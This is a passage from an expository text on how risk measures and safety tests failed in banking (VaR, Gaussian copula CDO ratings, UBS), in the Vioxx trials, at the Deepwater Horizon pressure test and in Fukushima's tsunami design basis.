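An accurate model has five or more exceptions 10.8 percent of the time, while a model that covers only 97 percent of days passes 12.8 percent of the time. If trading results follow a bell curve, the 97 percent model's VaR is about a fifth too low, and so is the bank's capital. The committee acknowledged that no single threshold would catch most bad models without also flagging many good ones. Repeating the test helps, because the 97 percent model has less than a 2 percent chance of passing in two separate years.

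Rare, very large losses are a more serious problem, and repeated testing does little to reveal them. Suppose a position earns a little almost every day but loses a ruinous amount about once in ten years. It causes no exceptions in most years and only one in the year of the ruinous loss, so the model stays in the green zone. The committee suggested that supervisors also consider the size of losses, but the bank might already have failed by the time they did.

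### Turning mortgages into AAA securities

A bank could make apparently safe securities out of risky mortgages by pooling them and dividing the claims on the pool into layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after the tranches below it are gone. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, illustrate this with a pool of two bonds, each with a 10 percent chance of default. The senior tranche fails only if both bonds default. The chance of that is 1 percent if the defaults are independent, but 10 percent, the same as for a single bond, if the bonds always default together. The safety of the senior tranche therefore depends on whether one cause can make many loans default at once, just as the safety of a reactor depends on whether one cause can disable all its emergency pumps. For mortgages, such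 causes include falling house prices and unemployment.

Banks and rating agencies usually modeled this dependence with a Gaussian copula. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, trace it to two mathematicians. Oldrich Vasicek worked out a model of defaults in a pool of loans between 1987 and 1991. About ten years later David Li recast such models using copulas, which actuaries had applied to the way one spouse's death raises the other's chance of dying. A copula combines separate probabilities into a joint one. The Gaussian version does it with bell curves:

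P(all n loans default) = Φᵨ(Φ⁻¹(p₁), …, Φ⁻¹(pₙ))

Here p₁ is the first loan's chance of default, and Φ⁻¹ converts it into a point on the bell curve. Φᵨ is the chance that n bell-curve variables, each pair with correlation ρ, all fall below their points. One can think of each variable as a borrower's fortunes, which depend partly on personal luck and partly on the economy, and more on the economy when ρ is higher.

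For a large pool of similar loans, Vasicek found a formula simple enough to calculate by hand:

P(more than a share x of the loans default) = 1 − Φ[(√(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x) − Φ⁻¹(p)) / √ρ]

Suppose a senior tranche of a mortgage pool is protected against losses of up to 10 percent of the pool's value. If each default costs half the value of the loan, the tranche loses money only when more than 20 percent of the borrowers default.

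| Each borrower's chance of default | Chance the senior tranche loses money, correlation 0.05 | Same, correlation 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 23 |
| 10% | 1 in 51 | 1 in 7 |

Raising the correlation from 0.05 to 0.30 does not change the average number of defaults, but it makes a loss on the senior tranche nearly 400 times as likely. If the correlation stays at 0.05 but the default rate is twice the estimate, a loss is about 170 times as likely.

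The Gaussian copula also wrongly makes extreme losses nearly independent of each other, even when the correlation is right for ordinary times. Suppose two securities have a correlation of 0.30, and one suffers a loss that had a 5 percent chance. The other then has a 14 percent chance of an equally unlikely loss. If the first loss had only a 0.1 percent chance, the figure for the second falls to 1.5 percent, and it approaches zero for still rarer losses. In a housing crash, losses tend to become more closely linked as prices fall, because more borrowers owe more than their homes are worth and many of them get into trouble together.

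### Assumed and actual defaults

Banks often pooled mortgage debt and divided it into tranches twice. They took lower-grade tranches from the first round, typically rated BBB, pooled them in a collateralized debt obligation (CDO) and divided that pool into new tranches. Most of the resulting CDO could be rated AAA. Coval and colleagues simulated both rounds. When they raised the default rate of the original bonds from 5 to 10 percent, the senior tranche from the first round lost only 0.01 percent of its expected payoff. A middle tranche from the second round, which had also qualified for AAA, lost half of its expected payoff.

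The rating agencies were poorly organized to notice the risk in CDOs (collateralized debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of other debt). MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, found that one group at each agency rated mortgage securities and another rated CDOs. The CDO group accepted the first group's ratings and then analyzed the pool much as it would a pool of corporate debt. Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between mortgage securities of the same type, the same figure it used for companies in one industry. The agencies had little data because subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit) had been turned into securities only since the 1990s, when house prices were mostly rising. According to Coval and colleagues, an investment firm discovered in March 2007 that another agency, Fitch, used a model that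 assumed house prices would always rise.

MacKenzie compared the default rates that Standard & Poor's assumed in its CDO software with what happened to American subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007.

| Original rating | Assumed chance of default within three years | Share in default by July 2009 | Actual rate as a multiple of the assumed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% | About 12 |
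| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% | About 190 |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% | About 330 |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% | About 115 |

The periods compared do not match exactly, because some of these securities were four years old by July 2009 and others only about two, but adjusting for age would not close gaps this large. AAA mortgage securities defaulted 12 times as often as assumed, yet only one in 1,000 had defaulted by then, partly because losses reach the senior tranches last. The AAA tranches of CDOs did far worse, because those CDOs consisted largely of BBB securities, more than half of which had failed. Over 80 percent of the CDOs made from such securities in 2007 suffered an "event of default", which typically meant that their assets, after downgrades, no longer covered the face value of the AAA tranches.

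### The positions missing from UBS's reports

UBS explained its losses to shareholders in April 2008, and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirmed the bank's account in all relevant respects. UBS had been making CDOs and selling most of the tranches, but it kept many of the "super senior" ones, which ranked above the other AAA tranches and paid too little interest to attract buyers. UBS could borrow cheaply, so it could profit from a tiny margin on a very large holding.

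UBS's risk staff treated an AAA rating on a CDO as equivalent to an AAA rating on a government or corporate bond, although a CDO's protection can erode quickly once defaults rise. They therefore considered the bank's AAA-rated CDO positions "VaR neutral" and left them out of key risk reports. The mortgage figures shown to senior managers also excluded hedged positions, even though some of the hedges covered only the first 2 to 4 percent of losses. On a $100 million position, such a hedge would pay at most $4 million, and UBS would bear any further loss. A limit on the face value of such holdings might have revealed their size, but UBS had none for most of its businesses.

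UBS's stress tests, which estimate losses in a hypothetical crisis, did not correct the mistake. They relied on historical data, and the bank had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic. The traders believed they could sell $50 billion of super senior CDOs at short notice or hedge them further. Some of the hedges came from specialist insurers, and UBS ignored the higher risk of these insurers failing if the CDOs they had insured lost value.

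UBS did receive some warnings. After losses at an investment unit it owned, its internal auditors told a risk committee that CDO tranches could deteriorate suddenly. The committee asked for a detailed review of the investment bank's own positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management* notes that trading teams were asking for higher risk limits in 2007 while the bank's own analysts were warning about subprime mortgages. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission judged the bank less harshly on this point because those analysts had not expected AAA securities to suffer.

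The commission found no evidence that anyone had knowingly taken incalculable risks for a bonus. The traders bought more super senior CDOs in the second quarter of 2007, which suggests they had confidence in them. The commission accepted that no one could have foreseen the practical effects of the crisis or its speed, but held that UBS had violated its legal duty to conduct its business properly.

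### Ratings as a target

Banks benefited from low measured risk whether or not the real risk was low. The highly rated positions at the center of UBS's losses required little capital. Ratings also mattered to other investors, since many funds could not buy anything below a certain grade. MacKenzie cites a count of more than 100 American federal laws and 50 regulations that incorporated credit ratings.

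Issuers paid the rating agencies to rate their securities. Moody's earned 44 percent of its revenue from CDOs and similar products in 2006, more than from corporate bonds, its traditional business. Internal emails that a Senate subcommittee released in 2010 suggest that agency staff felt pressure to protect market share and had some doubts about their ratings. One analysis found that, for mortgage pools of similar quality, the share rated below AAA fell by about 20 percent between mid-2005 and mid-2007. MacKenzie points out that this is equivalent to shrinking the protective layers from about 24 to 19 percent of a typical security. Standards did decline, but the change seems too small to explain default rates 12 to 330 times the assumed rates.

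Issuers could also exploit the models without help from the agencies' staff. Anyone could download Standard & Poor's CDO software and check whether a planned CDO would get large AAA tranches. Two people interviewed for *A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) said they had used optimization programs to find the highest-yielding pool of securities that would still earn the ratings they wanted. Investors usually demand higher yields on securities they consider riskier, so among pools that the model rated equally safe, these programs picked the ones investors considered riskiest. Those were likely to be the pools whose risk the model most understated. Even a model that was accurate for an average pool would have been wrong about pools chosen this way. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

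An older safeguard disappeared at the same time. The traditional buyers of BBB mortgage securities had examined the underlying loans carefully, because they would be among the first to lose money. By 2005 or 2006, CDOs were buying about 90 percent of these securities. CDO managers sometimes complained about the securities' quality, but they had to buy something to earn their fees.

### Blaming the formula

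In 2009 the Wired article *The formula that killed Wall Street* made Li's formula, the Gaussian copula, notorious. MacKenzie and Spears borrowed the title for one of their papers, but they think it is a mistake to blame the formula. Before the crisis they had interviewed eight financial modelers, five of whom gave an opinion of it. Four were critical, and one of them called it "fundamentally flawed". The fifth, who was trying out an alternative, came closest to defending it but admitted that it underestimated extreme events.

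Private doubts about the formula were common, but modelers kept using it because everyone around them did. If a trader's hedges agreed with the standard model, the bank's accountants could record the expected profit on a ten-year deal at once, and it would count toward that year's bonus. A trader who used a better model would appear to be badly hedged and might lose money for years before being proved right.

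MacKenzie and Spears write that the specialists who used the most sophisticated versions of the Gaussian copula did not lose enough to bring down their banks. The worst losses came from CDOs made of mortgage securities, which those specialists often did not examine. The rating agencies had mostly rated these CDOs with older, simpler models from the same family, so Li's own contribution mattered little. This defends Li better than it defends the Gaussian copula, since the agencies' versions helped produce the mistaken AAA ratings. The specialists' skepticism also did not help investors and senior managers who saw only the rating.

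Another view is that housing and leverage (how much a bank borrows relative to its capital) mattered more than any model. By the end of 2009, about 41 percent of subprime mortgages were in foreclosure or behind on payments. Falling house prices, unemployment and careless lending all contributed, and a better copula would not have made those borrowers pay. A bank with $3 of capital for every $100 of assets is ruined by a 3 percent loss that a bank with $10 would survive. Losses on CDOs made from mortgage and similar securities were only $290 billion of the $1.4 trillion in losses that the International Monetary Fund estimated in October 2008, and they played a small part in the failure of Lehman Brothers.

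But these CDO losses were concentrated in the institutions most important to the financial system. Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz's *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) attributes to CDOs $218 billion of the $520 billion in write-downs at major banks, insurers and asset managers. The models also contributed to leverage, because low risk figures let banks hold less capital. MacKenzie thinks it plausible, though unproven, that the CDOs' demand for mortgage securities encouraged worse lending. Housing and leverage probably explain more of the total damage than the models do, but the models help explain why banks thought the risk was acceptable.

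### From VaR to expected shortfall

In January 2016 the committee published a new standard that replaces VaR with expected shortfall as the basis for capital under banks' own models, as summarized in Management Solutions' *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016). Expected shortfall at 97.5 percent is the average loss in the worst 2.5 percent of cases. If losses follow a bell curve, it is almost equal to VaR at 99 percent. If the worst losses are much larger than a bell curve would predict, expected shortfall rises, but VaR may not.

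The change was still incomplete in December 2026. Canada and Japan had adopted the new standard, but in 2025 the European Union postponed its version a second time, to January 2027. The new rules still use VaR for backtesting, because supervisors can count exceptions more easily than they can check an average of rare losses. Expected shortfall also would not have revealed the positions UBS left out of its reports, because a bank can calculate it only for the risks it has recorded.

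## Vioxx and Deepwater Horizon: warning results explained away

The drug company Merck and the oil company BP each had a test result that pointed to danger, and each accepted a harmless explanation for it. Merck kept selling its painkiller Vioxx for four years after a trial found more heart attacks among patients who took it. In April 2010, an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 workers less than two hours after the decision to accept a test of the well.

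### The VIGOR trial

Vioxx is Merck's brand name for rofecoxib, a painkiller related to ibuprofen and naproxen. All three drugs work by blocking COX enzymes. COX-2 helps produce pain and inflammation, while COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining and helps blood platelets clump into clots. The older drugs block both enzymes, so they can cause bleeding ulcers. Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999, blocks mainly COX-2.

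Merck ran the VIGOR trial to find out whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen. In *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, Bombardier, Laine and colleagues (2000) report randomly assigning 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to take either 50 milligrams of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, or 1,000 milligrams of naproxen a day. On stomach safety, the results clearly favored Vioxx. Over a median of nine months, ulcers, bleeding and similar events occurred at a rate of 2.1 per 100 patients per year on Vioxx and 4.5 on naproxen.

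But 0.4 percent of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of the naproxen patients, a split of 17 heart attacks to 4. Chance was an unlikely explanation, because a split this uneven would occur in about one in 140 trials if the two drugs were equally safe for the heart. Unlike Grünenthal with its early reports of nerve damage, Merck accepted that there was something to explain. The paper presented the result as a reduction in heart attacks on naproxen and did not discuss the possibility that Vioxx caused them.

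Before the results came in, VIGOR's designers already expected that naproxen might prevent some clots through its effect on platelets, so they had independent committees review heart problems for a later analysis. But they planned no separate analysis of these problems within VIGOR, and they did not say what result would count against Vioxx.

### How much naproxen would have had to protect the heart

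There was evidence that naproxen might protect the heart. Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol (2001), in *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, reported that naproxen suppressed platelet clumping by 93 percent in laboratory tests, about as much as low-dose aspirin. A related drug, flurbiprofen, had cut heart attacks by 70 percent compared with placebo. But there was also reason to suspect Vioxx. By blocking COX-2, it reduced prostacyclin, a substance that widens blood vessels and discourages clots. Unlike older painkillers, it did this without also weakening the platelets.

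As Drazen (2005) later explained in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the trial could not show whether Vioxx had caused harm, naproxen had protected patients, or the difference was due to chance, because it had no placebo group. A placebo group of the same size as the other two could have distinguished the two drugs' effects. Patients on placebo would have had about as many heart attacks as those on Vioxx if naproxen accounted for the whole difference, and about as few as those on naproxen if Vioxx did. Leaving out a placebo group was reasonable, since patients with painful arthritis could hardly take a placebo for nine months.

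Mukherjee and his co-authors compared Vioxx patients with the placebo groups from four earlier aspirin trials. The heart attack rate was 0.74 percent per year on Vioxx and 0.52 percent on placebo. They acknowledged that comparing different trials is risky, especially since the Vioxx patients had rheumatoid arthritis, which itself raises the risk of heart attack. The comparison also supports both the explanation that Vioxx causes heart attacks and the explanation that naproxen prevents them, because the rate on naproxen was only about 0.15 percent, far below the placebo rate.

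The size of the difference was the better argument against Merck's explanation. If Vioxx was harmless, naproxen must have prevented about four out of five heart attacks. Aspirin prevents roughly one in three first heart attacks. Researchers later pooled 11 observational studies of naproxen and found a reduction of 14 percent, and the studies Merck had funded showed more protection than the others. A 14 percent reduction would have lowered 17 heart attacks to about 15, not to the four seen with naproxen.

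Naproxen does seem to be safer for the heart than some similar painkillers. Relias Media's *Is Naproxen the Safest NSAID for the Heart?* summarizes a large analysis from 2013, which found that high doses of naproxen carried less vascular risk than other drugs of this kind. Merck's explanation may therefore have accounted for part of the difference, which made it easier to accept as an explanation for the whole difference.

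### Three missing heart attacks

The published paper also left out three heart attacks, all in patients taking Vioxx. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) recalculated the results with these cases, which raised the count from 17 to 20 and the relative risk from 4.25 to 5. The three patients had no history of heart trouble that called for aspirin. The paper had reported no significant difference between the drugs among such patients, so most users could take the result as a problem for a small, high-risk group. Adding the missing cases changed the count in the lower-risk group from 9 versus 4 to 12 versus 4, which is much less reassuring, though still just short of statistical significance.

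The journal's editors had known about the three heart attacks since 2001, when the FDA published fuller data, but assumed they had happened too late to be included in the paper. A memorandum that emerged in lawsuits showed that at least two of the authors knew about them four and a half months before publication. The authors replied in 2006 that the heart attacks had occurred after a cutoff date set in advance. That cutoff was a month earlier than the one for stomach problems, so the trial counted Vioxx's benefits for longer than its harms. The omission damaged the authors' credibility, but the published figures contained the warning even without the three cases.

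### The APPROVe trial

The placebo comparison came from APPROVe, a trial Merck began enrolling people in in February 2000 to learn whether Vioxx could keep colon polyps from growing back. These patients did not need a painkiller, so half of them could take a placebo. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues report in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (2005) that 46 of 1,287 patients taking 25 milligrams of Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or other problems caused by clots, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. After allowing for time in the trial, the risk on Vioxx was 1.92 times the risk on placebo.

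| Trial | Compared with | Heart attacks on Vioxx | Heart attacks in the other group | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR, as published | Naproxen | 17 | 4 | 4.25 |
| VIGOR, with the missing cases | Naproxen | 20 | 4 | 5.0 |
| APPROVe | Placebo | 21 | 9 | 2.5 |

Merck learned of the result on 23 September 2004 and withdrew Vioxx worldwide a week later. By then an estimated 80 million people had taken it.

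The company said the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of use. In the first 18 months of APPROVe, 22 patients on Vioxx and 20 on placebo had clotting problems, compared with 24 and 6 in the second 18 months. But the early figures were also compatible with a doubled risk, and the researchers chose the 18-month division after seeing the data. The VIGOR trial had found its difference over a median of nine months. A review of 23 observational studies, reported in Patient Care Online's *Vioxx increased risk acute MI analysis finds*, also concluded that the danger began early.

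### Whether Merck could have known sooner

In November 2004 researchers at the universities of Berne and Bristol published a cumulative meta-analysis in *The Lancet*. They combined 18 trials in the order the results became available, to see when the danger could first have been detected. By the end of 2000, the trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients. The risk on Vioxx was 2.3 times that in the comparison groups, and a difference that large had only about a 1 percent probability of arising by chance. The researchers concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

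Sweden's drug regulator disagreed, according to *Kunne Vioxx ha vært trukket tidligere?* (2005), a commentary in a Norwegian medical journal. The regulator found that the meta-analysis had omitted relevant data, and held that no controlled data before APPROVe had shown Vioxx to be worse than placebo. The meta-analysis itself gives the second objection some support. In its trials, the risk on Vioxx was 2.93 times that on naproxen but only 1.04 times that on placebo. The combined figure therefore depended heavily on the comparison with naproxen, whose effect was the point in dispute.

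However, the placebo comparisons included so few heart attacks that the true ratio could have been anywhere from about a third to three. Most of those trials lasted only weeks or a few months. They could not show whether Vioxx was safe or dangerous.

A later analysis used only placebo-controlled trials, including some in patients without arthritis. HealthDay's *Rofecoxib cardiovascular risk apparent in late 2000* reported that by December 2000 the rate of death or clotting problems on Vioxx was 2.18 times that on placebo. Six months later, with more data, the rate was 35 percent higher than on placebo. Merck objected in a letter to The Irish Times, *'Nothing is more important than patient safety'*, that the authors were paid consultants to lawyers suing the company and had used unreliable methods. The shift in the estimate is a better reason for caution than the authors' fees. The evidence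 in 2000 was strong enough to require a trial designed to test whether Vioxx caused heart attacks, though it probably did not prove that it did.

Estimates of the harm are also uncertain. In 2005 David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Nobody can tell which patients these were, because heart disease is common without Vioxx. Such estimates multiply the drug's relative risk by the number of users and by their ordinary risk, which varies widely. The *Lancet* researchers calculated that Vioxx would cause one heart attack a year for every 556 patients like those in the trials, but one for every 70 older Medicaid patients in Tennessee. Many of the Medicaid patients already had heart disease, and the trials had mostly excluded such people.

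### The pressure test at Macondo

In April 2010 BP was preparing to leave its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico until another rig could arrive to produce the oil. Heavy drilling mud had been holding back the oil and gas by its weight. BP planned to replace much of the mud with seawater, which is lighter, so the cement at the bottom of the well would have to hold. A negative pressure test checks this before the mud is gone:

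1. The crew replaces some of the mud with seawater and closes a rubber seal around the drill pipe, so that the mud above the seal no longer presses on the well.
2. It opens the drill pipe at the top and lets the pressure fall to zero.
3. It closes the pipe and watches the pressure gauge, or leaves the pipe open and watches for flow.

If the well is sealed, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows. If the pressure rises again, oil or gas is probably entering the well.

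The crew began the test at about 5 p.m. on 20 April. In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reported that the crew released the pressure three times and that it climbed again each time they closed the pipe, finally reaching 1,400 pounds per square inch. A supervisor employed by Transocean, the rig's owner, reportedly attributed this to a "bladder effect", in which the heavy mud above the rubber seal would push down on it and squeeze the fluid below. The supervisor died in the explosion, so only other people's accounts of the discussion survive.

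BP's representatives asked for another test, this time on the kill line, a narrow pipe that runs from the rig to the valves on the seabed. The crew opened it for 30 minutes and saw no flow. Pressure in the drill pipe was still 1,400 pounds per square inch. At about 8 p.m. they decided the well had passed.

The drill pipe and the kill line both led to the space below the seal, so their pressures should have matched. A bladder effect could not explain the difference, because squeezed fluid would have raised the pressure in both, and the effect should have disappeared once the crew let some fluid out. A blocked kill line would explain both the pressure difference and the lack of flow. The crew had pumped in a thick fluid to keep the mud and seawater apart, and the commission thought it might have clogged the line, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo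 blowout*. BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010) also considers this possibility. If the line was blocked, the crew could not tell from 30 minutes without flow whether the cement had sealed the well.

The crew could have checked by opening the drill pipe once more. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) concludes that this would probably have revealed the connection to the oil reservoir. A month after the explosion, James Dupree, a BP senior vice president, told congressional staff that 1,400 pounds on one pipe and zero on the other was an unsatisfactory result, according to a committee document quoted in emptywheel's *BP fixed a negative pressure test before the well blew* (2010). Dupree knew by then what had happened, but he needed only the two readings to reach that judgment.

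No government regulation or written industry standard required BP to run the test or specified how to run or interpret it. BP and Transocean had no internal procedures for it, and BP had no effective rule requiring its staff to call the shore about confusing results. The commission's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) describes a telephone call shortly before 9 p.m. in which a BP engineer on shore questioned how the two pressures could differ. BP's representative on the rig answered that he was satisfied with the test. The crew was already replacing the mud with seawater, and the well exploded within the hour.

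### Why the bladder effect seemed plausible

Bayes' rule shows how much an explanation's appeal can depend on what people believed beforehand:

P(leak | reading) = P(reading | leak) × P(leak) / P(reading)

The left side is the probability of a leak after seeing the reading. P(leak) is the probability of a leak before the test, and P(reading) is the total probability of the reading from all causes. Suppose a leaking well produces a reading like Macondo's nine times out of ten. Suppose the crew also thinks a sealed well would produce it once in 100 tests through a bladder effect and once in 1,000 through a faulty gauge. These figures are illustrative.

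| Chance of a leak before the test | Chance of a leak after the reading | Chance of a bladder effect after the reading | Chance of a leak if a bladder effect is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 84% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 50% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 9% | 99% |

Two crews can reason correctly from the same reading and reach different conclusions, depending on how much they trust the cement. A crew that is almost certain the cement is sound will conclude that it is probably seeing a bladder effect, even though it considers such an effect rare, while a crew that doubts the cement will conclude that the well is leaking.

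The assumptions on the rig were poor. The commission found that available tests had indicated the cement might be unstable, and that BP had not adequately considered several other risks. It is unclear how much of this the people on the rig knew, but assuming a one in ten chance of a leak would have been easier to defend than assuming one in 1,000. The probability of a bladder effect was a guess made after the reading, when everyone already knew what it had to explain. Even an 8 percent chance of a leak is far too high to justify removing the mud when checking again would have taken perhaps an hour.

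The assumed benefit of naproxen could be adjusted to fit the Vioxx trial result. If naproxen prevents 14 percent of heart attacks, a split of 20 heart attacks on Vioxx to 4 on naproxen is about 34 times as likely if Vioxx doubles the risk as if it is harmless. Assuming that naproxen prevents 80 percent makes the same split about twice as likely if Vioxx is harmless as if it doubles the risk. But the 80 percent figure comes from the split. Before the trial, few people would have predicted that naproxen would work more than twice as well as aspirin.

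### Pass criteria fixed in advance

BP could have written the criterion for its test in one sentence: after the crew releases the pressure, it must stay at zero in every line for 30 minutes, or work stops until engineers on shore have found the cause. The well would have failed on the first attempt. Zero pressure on the kill line would not have been enough to pass while the drill pipe still showed pressure. The supervisor could still have proposed a bladder effect, but the people who wanted to continue would have had to show that it was real before the crew removed any mud.

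American offshore rules now work much like this. They require a negative pressure test on wells of this type, and the operator must get the regulator's approval for its procedure and success criteria beforehand. If the pressure builds up, the operator must investigate immediately.

A reasonable criterion for VIGOR would have required Merck to warn doctors and start a placebo-controlled trial of heart risk if heart attacks doubled and the increase was unlikely to be due to chance, even if the argument about naproxen was unsettled. The trial's safety board noticed an excess of heart problems partway through and recommended that independent experts review the cases without knowing which drug each patient had taken. But no one had decided how large an excess would require action. In *Point and Counterpoint*, a published exchange about the early warnings, researchers who defended their alarm conceded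 that heart problems were not among VIGOR's planned endpoints. NASA made the opposite mistake with its "safety factor of three" for eroded O-rings, a standard that officials devised after they had seen the damage.

Criteria set in advance can produce false alarms. A trial that checks 20 unrelated side effects, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, has a 64 percent chance of at least one. Researchers therefore need to limit such criteria to the most plausible and serious harms, and to tie them to further investigation rather than automatic withdrawal. They also cannot write a criterion for a harm that nobody has imagined, such as the limb defects thalidomide caused. In the Vioxx case, however, VIGOR's designers had thought about heart attacks before they enrolled any patients, so they could have written a criterion for them.

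APPROVe had no formal stopping rule either, yet its safety board recommended ending the trial two months early. The board could compare Vioxx with a placebo, which nobody could argue had protected the heart.

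## Fukushima: the tsunami the plant was designed for

A safety criterion set in advance protects people only if someone revises it when the evidence changes. When a tsunami about 13 meters high reached the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on 11 March 2011, the plant's license still required it to withstand tsunamis of up to 3.122 meters. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated in 2008 that seawater could rise to 15.7 meters on the site. According to *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012), TEPCO told its regulator about this result on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. Three reactors melted down within about three days of losing power.

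### From a judgment to a number

To set a design basis for flooding, engineers have to decide how many centuries of records to use, where earthquakes could start, how strong they could be and how much margin to add. Experts can reasonably disagree about each decision, but a builder needs a single height, and a license that states one doesn't show the disagreement behind it.

TEPCO based the plant's design tsunami height on a measurement at the port of Onahama, about 50 kilometers south of the site, where a tsunami from Chile had raised the water to 3.122 meters in 1960. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) criticizes the company for adding no margin. International practice at the time was to assume an earthquake larger than any on record, at the closest possible point to the plant. TEPCO also relied on only a few hundred years of records, although the usual aim was to cover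 events expected once in 10,000 years. A 400-year record has about a 4 percent chance of including such an event, and a one in three chance of including one expected once in 1,000 years.

The three-meter design wave influenced how high TEPCO built the plant. The natural ground was 30 to 35 meters above the sea, but TEPCO dug it down to 10 meters for the first four reactors and put the seawater pumps at 4 meters. This let it build on firm rock and, more importantly, made cooling water cheaper to pump. Ten meters seemed ample for a three-meter wave, but raising the reactors after they were built would have been expensive.

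Underestimating a flood also leads to failure more abruptly than underestimating an earthquake. The earthquake shook Unit 2 at up to 550 gal (1 gal is 1 cm/s²), more than the 438 gal that TEPCO's latest reassessment had allowed for. It apparently did no serious damage to safety equipment, because Japanese engineers build in large margins against shaking. But water that rises slightly above a doorsill can disable everything in the basement.

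### Seven estimates

In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for calculating tsunamis at nuclear plants. Engineers start from a standard list of earthquake sources, vary the position, depth and angle of each fault in a computer model, and take the highest wave. TEPCO ran 145 simulations and got a maximum height of 5.7 meters. But the list came from historical earthquakes, and it included none in the ocean trench directly off Fukushima, because there was no record of a large one there.

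That same year a government research body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, concluded that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench. Meanwhile, geologists were studying sediment left by a tsunami in 869, and some concluded that massive tsunamis had struck the region about once every thousand years. In 2008 TEPCO applied both ideas in what it called trial calculations. The heights below come from the IAEA and from the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014).

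| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height at the shore | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Chilean tsunami of 1960 | 3.1 m | Set the height of the site |
| 2002 | Civil engineers' method | 5.7 m | Raised the seawater pumps |
| 2007 | Disaster plans of two prefectures | 4.7 to 5.0 m | None needed |
| 2008 | Large earthquake in the trench off Fukushima | 8.4 to 10.2 m, and up to 15.7 m on land | Asked for more study |
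| 2008 | Model of the 869 earthquake | 8.7 to 9.2 m, with the main site dry | Asked for more study |
| 2009 | Civil engineers' method, newer data | 6.1 m | Raised the pumps again |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | About 13 m, and about 15.5 m on land | |

The 15.7 meters in the 2008 warning came from a calculation that placed a copy of an 1896 earthquake off Fukushima. Acton and Hibbs mistakenly attribute the warning to the model of the 869 earthquake. The smaller tsunami in that model would not have flooded the reactor buildings, but it was still a reason to act, because the water would have risen about three meters above the level to which TEPCO had protected its pumps, and most of the plant's emergency generators needed those pumps for cooling.

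In 2006, TEPCO's analysts had also presented an estimate that the chance of a tsunami above 10 meters was between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year, though the company regarded this as a trial of the method and not as a real frequency. At the higher rate, a plant would have about a one in 2,500 chance of being hit by such a wave in 40 years.

### TEPCO's reply

A TEPCO spokesman told Nuclear Engineering International that the company had done the 2008 analysis "voluntarily by assuming severe conditions without reasonable wave source models". He also denied reports that the regulator had instructed TEPCO to prepare for a larger tsunami. The company later told the National Research Council that it had not acted at once because there was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, neither the civil engineers nor government agencies assumed a large source there, and nobody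 had settled where the 869 earthquake began.

Both the 2008 model and the civil engineers' list were hypothetical. The model placed an earthquake more than 100 kilometers from where it had happened, and the list rested on the assumption that a stretch of an active trench with no large earthquake on record would not produce one.

Like TEPCO, the government's Central Disaster Management Council declined in 2007 to plan for a large earthquake off Fukushima. Most Japanese seismologists thought the trench could not produce a magnitude 9 earthquake, although researchers argued in two papers published abroad in 2007 and 2008 that any such trench could. Even in its most severe trial calculation, TEPCO assumed a much weaker earthquake than the one that struck.

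TEPCO's slowness is harder to defend than its doubts. In 2009 it asked the civil engineers to review their method, a task they expected to take about three years. The National Research Council's committee found this lack of urgency "puzzling", because TEPCO had acted quickly on earthquakes. After an earthquake struck another of its plants in 2007, the company gave Fukushima Daiichi an earthquake-resistant emergency center and a fire-suppression system that could also inject water into the reactors. During the tsunami study, TEPCO could have sealed entrances or put spare equipment on higher ground. The committee thought such measures might not have stopped the flooding but could have reduced the damage and helped operators restore power sooner.

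### One flood, many backups

The plant had seven outside power lines, 13 emergency diesel generators and several sets of batteries. On paper these were layers of protection, each ready if the one before it failed. The disaster removed them in about 50 minutes:

1. The earthquake cut every outside line. Six of the seven led to the same substation, and some shared pylons.
2. The reactors shut down automatically, but their fuel still gave off heat. Twelve generators started as intended, and the thirteenth was out of service for inspection.
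3. The tsunami flooded the seawater pumps and then the basements, where most of the generators stood.
4. Two air-cooled generators, which TEPCO had added in the 1990s, stood above the water and stayed dry. But their switchboards were in a basement, and the flood destroyed those.
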